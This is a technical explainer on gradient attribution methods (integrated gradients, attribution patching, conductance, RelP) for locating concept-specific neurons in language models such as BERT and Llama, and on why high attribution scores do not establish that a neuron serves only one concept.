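# Gradient Attribution for Finding Concept-Specific Neurons, and the Problem of Specificity

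## Neurons, concepts and what it means to link them

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a chosen output. Researchers apply these methods to neurons, the network's individual numerical units, to find where a language model holds a concept such as a fact, a language or an emotion. They score every neuron on text related to the concept and call the highest-scoring ones the neurons "for" that concept. The problem of specificity is the separate question of whether those neurons serve only that concept.

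Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave an early example in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanks in sentences, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin" and ended up with two, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. Then they collected web sentences containing both "Ireland" and "Dublin", blanked out "Dublin", and measured how strongly each sentence activated the pair. "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" produced an average activation of 5.77. A sentence calling Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland produced 1.27, and one about enjoying the Dublin experience produced −0.30.

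High scores on prompts about Ireland's capital do not establish that the two neurons are about the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. The country's name alone does not explain the activation, since the weak sentences mention Ireland too, but the two strongest sentences share the words "capital and largest city" as well as the fact. The neurons might be about capitals in general, in which case they should also score highly on "The capital of France is ___". If they promote the word "Dublin", they should matter for "James Joyce was born in ___", and if they are about Ireland after all, they should matter for a question about its currency. They might even help with answering fill-in-the-blank questions of any kind. Only testing the neurons on other prompts can distinguish these explanations.

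### The MLP layer

BERT is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the classic form of the MLP, which in two steps is

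$$a = \sigma(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad m = W_2\, a + b_2 .$$

Here $h$ is the incoming hidden state, $a$ is the list of hidden activations, and $m$ is the output, which the model adds back to the hidden state. In the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues used, $h$ has 768 entries and $a$ has 3,072. The model's twelve layers have 36,864 hidden activations in total for each token, and each of these activations is a neuron in the strict sense.

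Neuron $i$ has an input vector, row $i$ of $W_1$, and an output vector, column $i$ of $W_2$. The better the hidden state matches the input vector, the larger the number that goes into the nonlinear function $\sigma$, which lets large positive values through and shrinks negative ones to near zero. The layer multiplies the output vector by the result, called the neuron's activation, and adds the product to its output.

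Newer models such as Meta's Llama 3 use a gated form called SwiGLU, in which two matrices read the hidden state and the layer multiplies their results entry by entry:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, h), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\, a .$$

The neuron is still one entry of $a$, the value just before the last matrix (the "down projection"). Because the second factor can be negative, a gated neuron can take large values of either sign, and large negative values may occur on quite different text from large positive ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies Llama 3.1 8B, therefore attaches a plus or minus sign to each neuron's number.

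### What papers call a neuron

Not every paper uses "neuron" in this sense. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for interpretable neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and defines them as the 192 coordinates of the hidden state at each of twelve layers. In image networks the unit is usually a channel, a small filter that the network slides across the picture. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus inspected such filters in 2014 and, as Barez and colleagues recount, found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in deeper ones. A channel produces an activation for each place in the picture, so its score also depends on how the researcher pools these activations. In transformers, researchers must similarly choose how to handle token positions. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, while Arora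 and colleagues treat the same unit at two token positions as two separate objects.

A score for one kind of unit does not carry over to another. In an MLP, $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $a$ separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation and form a privileged basis. No comparable operation singles out the axes of the hidden state. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the hidden state, and every matrix that reads or writes it to match, which would change the coordinates but not the model's behaviour.

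The arithmetic of attribution leads to the same conclusion. The simplest attribution score is a unit's value times the derivative of the model's output with respect to that unit. If $g_j$ is this derivative for entry $j$ of the MLP output and $W$ is the MLP's last weight matrix, a hidden neuron scores $a_i \sum_j W_{ji}\, g_j$ and an output coordinate scores $g_j \sum_i W_{ji}\, a_i$. Apart from the bias term, the two sets of scores have the same total. But in BERT, each neuron's score sums terms over all 768 coordinates, while each coordinate's score sums terms over all 3,072 neurons. A coordinate can therefore rank at the top because of hundreds of neurons that have nothing else in common.

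Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of unit matters. Using sentences that test subject-verb agreement, they looked for small sets of units that preserve the model's preference for the correct verb when every other unit is set to its average value. Sets of hidden activations could be about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates.

### Gradients and ablation

Let $y$ be the output of interest, say the probability that BERT gives to "Dublin". The gradient of $y$ with respect to a neuron is the rate at which $y$ changes when the neuron's activation moves slightly and the later layers respond as usual:

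$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} \approx \frac{y(a_i + \varepsilon) - y(a_i)}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for a small } \varepsilon .$$

Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient for every neuron in one backward pass, so gradients are attractive for searching tens of thousands of neurons. But a gradient is a rate of change, and it can be steep even when a neuron's activation is zero, so it doesn't by itself measure the neuron's contribution. The simplest remedy is to multiply the gradient by the activation. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the activation increases from zero to its actual value.

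Ablation is more direct. The researcher replaces the activation with zero, its average over a dataset or some other value, runs the rest of the model, and records how $y$ changes. Zero is the easiest choice, but it may lie outside the neuron's normal range and put the model in a state unlike any that real text produces. Ablating BERT's neurons one at a time would also take 36,864 runs for a single prompt, so researchers commonly use gradients to pick candidates and ablation to check them. When Dai and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had found for each fact, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average.

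### How a concept enters the method

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. Attribution methods take a set of prompts and an output to explain, rather than a concept itself, and the researcher names the concept. Dai and colleagues drew their prompts from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several phrasings for each of a few dozen relations, such as "is a member of". Their method represents the capital of Ireland as a handful of these phrasings plus the answer "Dublin". Knauer and Rodner use diagnostic codes from emergency patients' records as concepts, such as the code for transport accidents.

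Everything the labelled examples have in common is therefore part of the concept, whether the researcher intended it or not. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search of Dai and colleagues to grammar instead of facts, using the words "this", "that", "these" and "those". One BERT neuron scored highly for both plural words. Setting it to zero also made "both", "several" and "multiple" less probable, which suggests that the neuron represents plurality. However, it also lowered the probability of "scattered", an adjective that appears more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The four labelled words were therefore not enough to tell whether the neuron responds to grammatical number or to words that often occur together. Niu and colleagues argue that such neurons hold patterns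 of token expression, which they do not consider knowledge.

The choice of competing concepts matters just as much. Knauer and Rodner measure selectivity by dividing a neuron's association with one diagnostic code by the sum of its associations with all the codes in the set. They point out that a smaller set tends to give higher values. The measure also covers only the codes included in the set.

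### Firing, contribution and specificity

The phrase "a neuron for capitals" can mean three things. The first is that the neuron fires for the concept, so its activation is high on text about capitals and lower elsewhere. The second is that the neuron contributes to the concept's output, so the model would be less likely to name the right capital without it. The third and most demanding is that the neuron does this only for capitals. Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third, because the third also depends on the neuron's effect on every competing concept.

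A neuron can fire strongly while contributing almost nothing to the model's answer. Dai and colleagues picked one set of neurons by gradient and, for comparison, another by how active they were on the prompts for a fact. Setting the gradient-picked neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, while setting the highly active ones to zero lowered it by only 1.5%. The highly active neurons were nearly as active on random sentences.

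Neurons whose firing suggests some other subject can also contribute to an output. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Attribution gave 257 neurons high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Several of the competing readings in the Dublin case thus have counterparts here, all in one model. A language model wrote the descriptions from the text that activates each neuron, and they do not always match the group. One "Dallas" neuron fires primarily for Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

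For this reason *ADAG*, a follow-up by the same team (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives each group of neurons two descriptions, one for the input tokens that drive it and one for the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% before any intervention. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" instead. Most groups had little effect on the top answers when ablated alone.

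A neuron can contribute to an answer without being specific to it, as one neuron from the "say a capital" group shows. Arora and colleagues rescaled this single neuron, in layer 23, and switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of their 50 questions, which is good evidence that it contributes. Someone who had searched with only the Dallas question would have listed it among the neurons for Austin, although it also contributes to answers naming other states' capitals. Since all 50 questions asked for a capital, the experiment doesn't show whether the neuron helps with questions about mayors or currencies.

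The hope of finding neurons that meet the strictest claim is older than language models. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) recounts a 1969 lecture in which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin joked about a surgeon who cut out the brain cells for a patient's mother, left the general idea of a mother intact, and moved on to "grandmother cells". *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quiroga et al., 2005) later reported real neurons that fired for very different pictures of one person and sometimes for the written name. But the best known of these concept cells, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

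Specificity isn't needed to explain how a model reached an answer, but it is essential for acting on one concept in a model without affecting others. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a certain neuron fires will raise false alarms on every other subject that activates that neuron. Similarly, an edit that changes a model's answer about the capital of Ireland should not change its answer about the capital of France. Researchers who edit models call this requirement locality and, as Niu and colleagues explain, test for it alongside reliability (whether the answer changes at all) and generality (whether the change survives rephrasing).

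Removing a neuron is the hardest case because it also removes the neuron's other functions. Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information, such as place of birth. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set the vectors those neurons add to the hidden state to zero. They then measured perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct text. For place of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on the target relation and only from 120.3 to 121.6 on the others. For work location, it rose by 141% on the target and 10% on the others. These results are encouraging, but the figure for the other relations is an average over all of them, so it could hide serious damage to a closely related one, such as occupation when work location is erased.

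## What a gradient attribution score measures

Dai and colleagues used attribution scores to pick the neurons they erased, so what their experiment shows depends on what those scores measure. Several formulas are called attribution scores, and they can give different results for the same neuron on the same prompt. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the prompt, and let $F(a)$ be the chosen output, such as the probability of "Dublin", as a function of this activation alone. To compute $F$, one would set the neuron to different values, hold the rest of its layer and all earlier layers fixed, and recompute the later layers.

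### From the gradient to attribution patching

The plain gradient is $F'(a)$, the slope of this curve at the neuron's actual activation. Computing it takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass.

Gradient × activation, $a\,F'(a)$, costs the same and has a clearer meaning. If the tangent at $a$ were a perfect guide to the curve, setting the neuron to zero would give

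$$F(0) \approx F(a) - a\,F'(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(a) - F(0) \approx a\,F'(a).$$

The left side of the second formula is the zero-ablation effect, which is how much the output falls when the researcher sets the neuron to zero. Gradient × activation is therefore a first-order estimate of that effect. It is exact if the curve is a straight line between 0 and $a$.

Zero need not be the point of comparison. In activation patching, the researcher runs a second, contrasting prompt, records the neuron's activation $a'$ there, and inserts this value into the run on the original prompt. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the result from the gradient:

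$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a)\,F'(a).$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score all neurons at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that exact patching of every neuron at every token position would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. They tested attribution patching on prompt pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China".

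With $a' = 0$, the formula gives gradient × activation with the sign reversed, because patching measures the change caused by removing the original value. Arora and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a positive score means the neuron supported the output.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A tangent line can be a poor approximation of a nonlinear function. Suppose $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$ and the neuron's activation is 3. The output is 1, and zeroing the neuron would reduce it to 0, so the ablation effect is 1. But the function is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient and gradient × activation are both 0.

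*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses this problem, called saturation, and the opposite problem, overshoot. Overshoot occurs, for example, when $F(a) = \max(a - 1, 0)$ and the activation is 1.1. The output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient × activation is 1.1, eleven times the true effect.

Integrated gradients fixes both errors by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the actual value. For one neuron and a baseline of zero, the score is

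$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = a \int_0^1 F'(\alpha a)\, d\alpha .$$

Substituting $u = \alpha a$ turns the right side into $\int_0^a F'(u)\,du$, which equals $F(a) - F(0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. If only this neuron varies and the integral is exact, integrated gradients equals the zero-ablation effect. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the score is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$.

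In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $S$ steps. Dai and colleagues used 20:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) \approx \frac{a}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} F'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,a\right).$$

In the saturated example, the first six of these steps fall on the slope and the sum is 0.9, slightly below the exact value. With a single step, the formula reduces to gradient × activation.

The identity also means that integrated gradients uses more computation than necessary for a single neuron. It takes $S$ backward passes per neuron, whereas ablation gives the exact answer in one forward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates the computation needed for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 days of GPU time for one task. Doing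 this for every neuron would take much longer, because a model has far more neurons than heads.

### When neurons move together

When Dai and colleagues run integrated gradients on a whole network of neurons, their code almost certainly scales all the neurons in a layer together, although the formula in their paper varies one neuron and holds the others fixed. Following the formula would require 36,864 neurons × 20 steps × 9 prompts, or about 6.6 million gradients per fact, yet they report an average of 13.3 seconds. Scaling all 3,072 neurons of a layer from zero together and reading off all their gradients at each step would take only 2,160 passes, which fits the reported time much better.

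Arora and colleagues also write the formula for a single neuron. But they count ten backward passes for integrated gradients in a model with more than 450,000 neurons per token, so they presumably vary the neurons together too.

Once neurons move together, the identity with ablation no longer holds for each of them. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the list of activations in a layer. The joint score of neuron $i$ is

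$$\mathrm{IG}^{\text{joint}}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha \mathbf{a})\, d\alpha ,$$

and only the sum over the layer has a simple meaning: it equals $F(\mathbf{a}) - F(\mathbf{0})$, the effect of zeroing the entire layer.

Integrated gradients can give redundant neurons different scores depending on whether the path varies one neuron or both together. Take two neurons in one layer with $F(a, b) = \min(a + b, 1)$ and $a = b = 1$. Either neuron alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum. If $a$ varies while $b$ stays at 1, the output never changes, so integrated gradients and ablation both give $a$ a score of 0. The same is true of $b$. On the joint path, where both activations equal $\alpha$ as it goes from 0 to 1, the output is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. It rises until $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and then stays flat, so each neuron scores $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

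The score of 0 is right for someone who plans to switch off a single neuron, while $\tfrac{1}{2}$ is more useful for finding everything that supports an answer. But a researcher who ranks neurons on the joint path and then checks them by ablating one at a time may wrongly dismiss both members of such a pair as false positives.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, also moves many neurons at once, but its path starts at the network's input. The researcher blends a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image or a zero word vector, gradually into the real input $x$, and the neurons take whatever values the network computes along the way. With $y$ as the output, the conductance of neuron $i$ is

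$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\, \frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha ,$$

where both sets of derivatives belong to the blended input at step $\alpha$. The first expression follows each input entry's influence through the neuron. The second adds up small changes in the neuron's activation, each multiplied by the gradient at that moment. It is also much cheaper, because $S$ backward passes cover all neurons. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this equivalence and calls the resulting method Neuron Integrated Gradients. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied it to a model that ranks documents for a search query.

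The conductances in a layer add up to the difference between the output on $x$ and the output on $x'$. A unit's conductance need not match the effect of ablating it. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the two for filters in an image classifier, using 100 photographs. The drop in the predicted label's score when they removed a filter had a correlation of 0.79 with the filter's conductance and 0.92 with its gradient × activation. They warn that removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient and so favours gradient × activation.

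Their second test had no such bias. They used each score to choose a few filters, then trained a classifier on those filters to distinguish five kinds of image. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient × activation. With twenty, the gap was smaller, at 88% and 84%. The better score therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the effect of single ablations or to find units that carry information about a class.

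### RelP and frozen nonlinearities

RelP, short for relevance patching, aims for better estimates without the extra passes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a different coefficient $\rho$:

$$(a' - a)\,\rho .$$

To obtain $\rho$, RelP treats certain parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. This leaves the forward pass and the model's output unchanged. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. Its ordinary slope is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma'(z)$. RelP freezes the factor $\sigma(z)$ at its current value, so the slope becomes $\sigma(z)$. Multiplying this slope by $z$ gives $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$, which is exactly the function's change between 0 and $z$. RelP therefore uses the slope of the straight line from the origin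 to the point on the curve instead of the slope of the tangent.

RelP also freezes the denominator of each normalisation layer, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. It does the same to the attention weights, which determine how much information each token receives from the others. In a gated MLP, where two activations $u$ and $v$ are multiplied, RelP halves the gradient passed to each, because otherwise the product $uv$ would be counted twice, once for $u$ and once for $v$.

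The same idea works on the two toy functions. At $a = 3$, $\min(a, 1)$ equals $a$ times $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and freezing the $\tfrac{1}{3}$ gives a score of 1. For the redundant pair, the frozen factor is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so each neuron scores $\tfrac{1}{2}$. On this pair, RelP therefore agrees with the joint path and not with single ablations. Any score that always divides the full output among the neurons must also disagree with single ablations here.

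| Score | Backward passes per prompt, for all $N$ neurons | Saturation: $\min(a,1)$ at $a=3$ | Redundancy: $\min(a+b,1)$ at $a=b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 each |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 0 | 0 each |
| Attribution patching, with $a'=0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | $S \times N$ | 1 | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | $S \times$ number of layers | 1 | ½ each |
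| Conductance, if activations grow in proportion to the input | $S$ | 1 | ½ each |
| RelP, with $a'=0$ | 1 | 1 | ½ each |
| Zero-ablation | none, but $N$ forward passes | 1 | 0 each |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They compared estimated patching effects with exact ones over 100 prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, while those from RelP had a correlation of 0.956. However, these results are for the combined output of an MLP layer, where attribution patching does especially badly, and they don't apply to single neurons. Arora and colleagues, who applied RelP to individual neurons, also found that it worked better than integrated gradients.

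When attention weights are frozen, the score leaves out any effect a neuron has on the answer by changing which tokens a later attention step draws on. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, and they note that researchers must choose suitable rules for each kind of architecture.

### Output, baseline and sign

Even with one formula, the ranking of neurons depends on the output. A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let $z_v$ and $p_v$ be the logit and probability of token $v$. For the correct token $t$,

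$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a} = p_t \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial a} \right).$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient of $\log p_t$. On one prompt, $p_t$ is the same for all neurons, so gradient × activation ranks them identically whether the output is the probability or its logarithm. The usual loss, $-\log p_t$, only reverses the signs. Across several prompts the rankings can differ, because the probability version multiplies each prompt's scores by $p_t$ and so gives less weight to prompts where the model assigns the right answer a low probability. The bracket also shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. This is another case of saturation, at the very end of the network, and it makes the scores for both probability and loss small when the model is confident, even if many neurons support the answer.

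The logit avoids this final saturation, but a neuron that raises all logits equally scores well when the output is the logit of "Dublin", even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For their question about the capital of Dallas's state, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the output, so a neuron that supported only one of the runners-up could also score well.

A logit difference, such as the logit of "Dublin" minus that of "Paris", cancels any effect that a neuron has equally on both logits. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every capital city, and another adds 1 to the logit of "Dublin" alone. The general neuron ranks first when the score uses only the "Dublin" logit. Subtracting the "Paris" logit lowers the general neuron's score to 0 and leaves the Dublin neuron's at 1. Subtracting the "Cork" logit instead lowers neither score, because Cork is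 not a capital, so the general neuron ranks first again.

The baseline can change the ranking in the same way. Suppose two neurons both have a gradient of 1. The first has an activation of 3 on both the prompt about Ireland's capital and the one about France's. The second has an activation of 1 on the Irish prompt and 0 on the French one. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 3 and 1. With the French prompt as the baseline, they are 0 and 1. The first neuron may still be necessary for naming Dublin, but comparing the two prompts can't show this because its activation is the same on both.

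Researchers must also decide whether to keep the sign of each score. A neuron that strongly suppresses "Dublin" has a large negative score, so a ranking by absolute value places it among the neurons that promote "Dublin". When researchers average scores over many prompts, the ranking also depends on whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. A neuron that contributes +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the others scores 2 if they take absolute values first and 0 if they average first. A neuron that contributes +1 on every prompt scores 1 either way, so the order determines which of the two ranks higher. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, because errors in the estimates could otherwise hide neurons whose positive and negative effects partly cancel. They also observed a few units that mattered only for one particular name. Averaging over many names makes such a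 unit look unimportant, although it may be the most specific one in the network.

### Errors in the estimates and their remedies

Kramár and colleagues looked for important neurons and attention components that attribution patching ranks low, and traced many of these misses to two causes. One was saturation in attention, where a small change to an already extreme attention weight has almost no effect but a large change does. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

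The other cause was cancellation. A neuron may raise the output directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the score comes to 0.1 and the neuron drops far down the list. Kramár and colleagues counter this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputing all the scores, and averaging their absolute values. This takes one additional backward pass per layer. On one pair of prompts in Pythia 12B, a research model, it corrected the most serious misses among the neurons. The benefit shrank over many prompts because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when many prompts are used. Their study covers the order of the scores, not their size.

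Zhang and Wang later compared gradient estimates with exact patching effects when they replaced one word of the prompt with a random one. The median error was about 4% in one small Pythia model and 6% in a larger one for neurons measured after the nonlinear function, as Dai and colleagues measure them. The error was 33–35% in three models for neurons measured before that function. The choice of output mattered less. In one layer of Pythia, errors before the nonlinear function were 33% for the logit, 39% for a logit difference, and 41% for probability and loss.

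There are two reasons for caution in concluding from these medians that single neurons are the easy case. First, zeroing a unit can be a larger change than swapping a word. For attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the median error rose from 7% to 18% when Zhang and Wang used zeroing instead of word swaps. Second, a median gives little information about the top of the ranking. On factual prompts, the average error for the five most influential heads in the same model was 52% of the full range of true effects. Comparable figures for the top-ranked neurons would be more useful for judging lists of concept neurons.

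Zhang and Wang also propose a correction. When the activation changes by $\delta$, it adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$F(a + \delta) - F(a) \approx \delta\,F'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 F''(a).$$

The curvature $F''$ must be computed from the whole network. In their measurements, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function and almost unrelated to it. The correction takes about three times as long as attribution patching. It reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons before the nonlinear function, but only by 2–7% after it. On the flat part of $\min(a, 1)$, where the neuron is fully saturated, the gradient and the curvature are both zero, so the corrected score remains 0 unless one splits the path into several steps. Zhang and Wang do this in a version that takes more computation.

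In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that most errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They therefore patch 256 components per layer exactly, using some to estimate the typical error and the rest to check the highest scores. They then shift all remaining estimates by the median error. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this left 17–26% less error than using the same computing time only to check the highest scores. But every unmeasured neuron in a layer gets the same shift, so their order within the layer doesn't change, and a ranking improves less than the error figures suggest.

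Other tests show that estimates that are accurate in one model or at one stage of training may not be accurate in another. In π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and exact patching ($r = 0.089$). *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in small transformers at the end of training, the estimates ran opposite to the measured effects. It links the failure to small gradients and uses integrated gradients instead.

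*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that normalisation layers cause such errors. It found that attribution patching on the hidden state was about as inaccurate in GPT-2 as in a retrained version without normalisation layers. Checking the top candidates by exact patching exposes false positives but cannot recover a neuron that attribution ranked too low to be checked.

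### No term for other concepts

Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure specificity, because every formula above takes only a neuron, a prompt or pair of prompts, and an output. If the neuron's behavior changed on every other prompt, its score would stay the same.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found filters in their image classifier that had high conductance for several photographs with different labels. One filter responded to glare and another to red areas. Each filter did contribute to these predictions, but the scores for any one photograph did not show that the filter also contributed to the others.

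Contrastive scores are a partial exception. A logit difference subtracts the neuron's effect on one competing answer, and a contrasting prompt subtracts its activation on one competing input. Either can remove a neuron whose effect or activation is the same in both cases, but only for the competitor the researcher chose. Subtracting the effect on "Paris" from the effect on "Dublin" removes a neuron that promotes capitals in general, but a neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in any context keeps its full score.

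## From scores to a list of neurons for a concept

An attribution score describes one neuron on one prompt, but a concept covers many prompts, so a researcher who wants a list of neurons for a concept has to choose the prompts, a minimum score, and how many prompts a neuron must reach that score on. Dai and colleagues established this procedure with BERT in 2021. BERT is now of historical interest, but researchers still use the procedure. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons that hold knowledge about social bias.

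### The knowledge-neuron procedure

Dai and colleagues begin with several phrasings of each fact. The 34 relations they took from ParaRel have 8.63 phrasings on average, which makes 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. They score the neurons on every prompt with integrated gradients and keep those whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. From these they keep only the neurons that pass the cut on more than a fraction $p$ of the fact's prompts. If $A_i(x_k)$ is the score of neuron $i$ on prompt $k$ of $n$, the neuron joins the list when

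$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[A_i(x_k) > 0.2\,\max_j A_j(x_k)\right] > p .$$

The starting value of $p$ is 0.7, so with nine prompts a neuron must pass on at least seven. Finally, $p$ is raised or lowered for each relation in steps of 0.05 until that relation's facts have two to five neurons on average.

The lists are therefore short by design. Niu and colleagues reran the search and counted the neurons it returned before this last adjustment. With $p$ fixed at 70%, it returned an average of 0.2 neurons per fact for one relation and 10.5 for another. To reach the intended length, they had to lower $p$ to about 52% for people's fields of work and raise it to about 81% for the instruments that musicians play.

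Because the 0.2 cutoff is relative to the highest score, at least one neuron passes on every prompt, even if no neuron contributes much. A dominant neuron can also raise the cutoff enough to exclude more specific ones. If a neuron for capitals in general scores 10 and a neuron for Dublin alone scores 1.5, only the general one passes.

The highly active neurons that Dai and colleagues used for comparison come from the same procedure, with activations in place of attribution scores.

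| | Lists from attribution scores | Lists from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

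The lists from attribution overlap much less between facts, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons are more exclusive to their facts. Whether the neurons are in fact more exclusive depends on what the sharing filter removes.

### What paraphrases have in common

Dai and colleagues phrase each fact in several ways to remove false positives, meaning neurons that express something other than the fact, such as syntax or vocabulary. They assume that all phrasings of a fact use the neurons that express it, and that sufficiently diverse phrasings have different false positives.

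The filter removes neurons that depend on one wording. For example, if only some of the prompts contain the word "city", a neuron that responds to "city" will fail on the others. But the filter can keep neurons for Ireland, for capitals in general, for the word "Dublin" or for filling in blanks, because every phrasing of the question about Ireland's capital involves all of these.

A neuron that helps BERT fill in blanks of any kind would appear on almost every list. Lists for different relations have only 0.09 neurons in common on average, so such neurons must be rare on BERT's lists.

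The figures give much less information about neurons that promote the answer word. Two facts with different relations usually have different answers, such as a city and a language, so their lists would have little in common even if they contained only neurons for the answer word. Within a relation, many facts have the same answer, as when dozens of countries belong to one continent. Only two of ParaRel's relations, "capital" and "capital of", have a different answer for each subject. Some of the overlap of 1.23 may therefore come from pairs with identical answers. The averages do not separate these explanations. One could do so by comparing facts that have the same answer but different relations with facts that have the same relation but different answers.

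The test with web sentences, which Dai and colleagues ran for all their facts, has the same weakness. In sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, they hid the answer, and the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485. In sentences that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer, they hid a random word, and the average was 0.019. The two groups differ in the missing word as well as in the fact, so neurons for the answer word could produce the same gap. The sentences about Dublin are better evidence against this explanation, because activation varied widely even though the missing word was always "Dublin", but they cover only one fact.

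Low average overlap does not make the neurons exclusive to single facts, either. With 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts, the lists contain about 115,000 entries, and BERT has only 36,864 neurons. Even if the entries were spread evenly across all the neurons in the model, each neuron would appear on about three lists.

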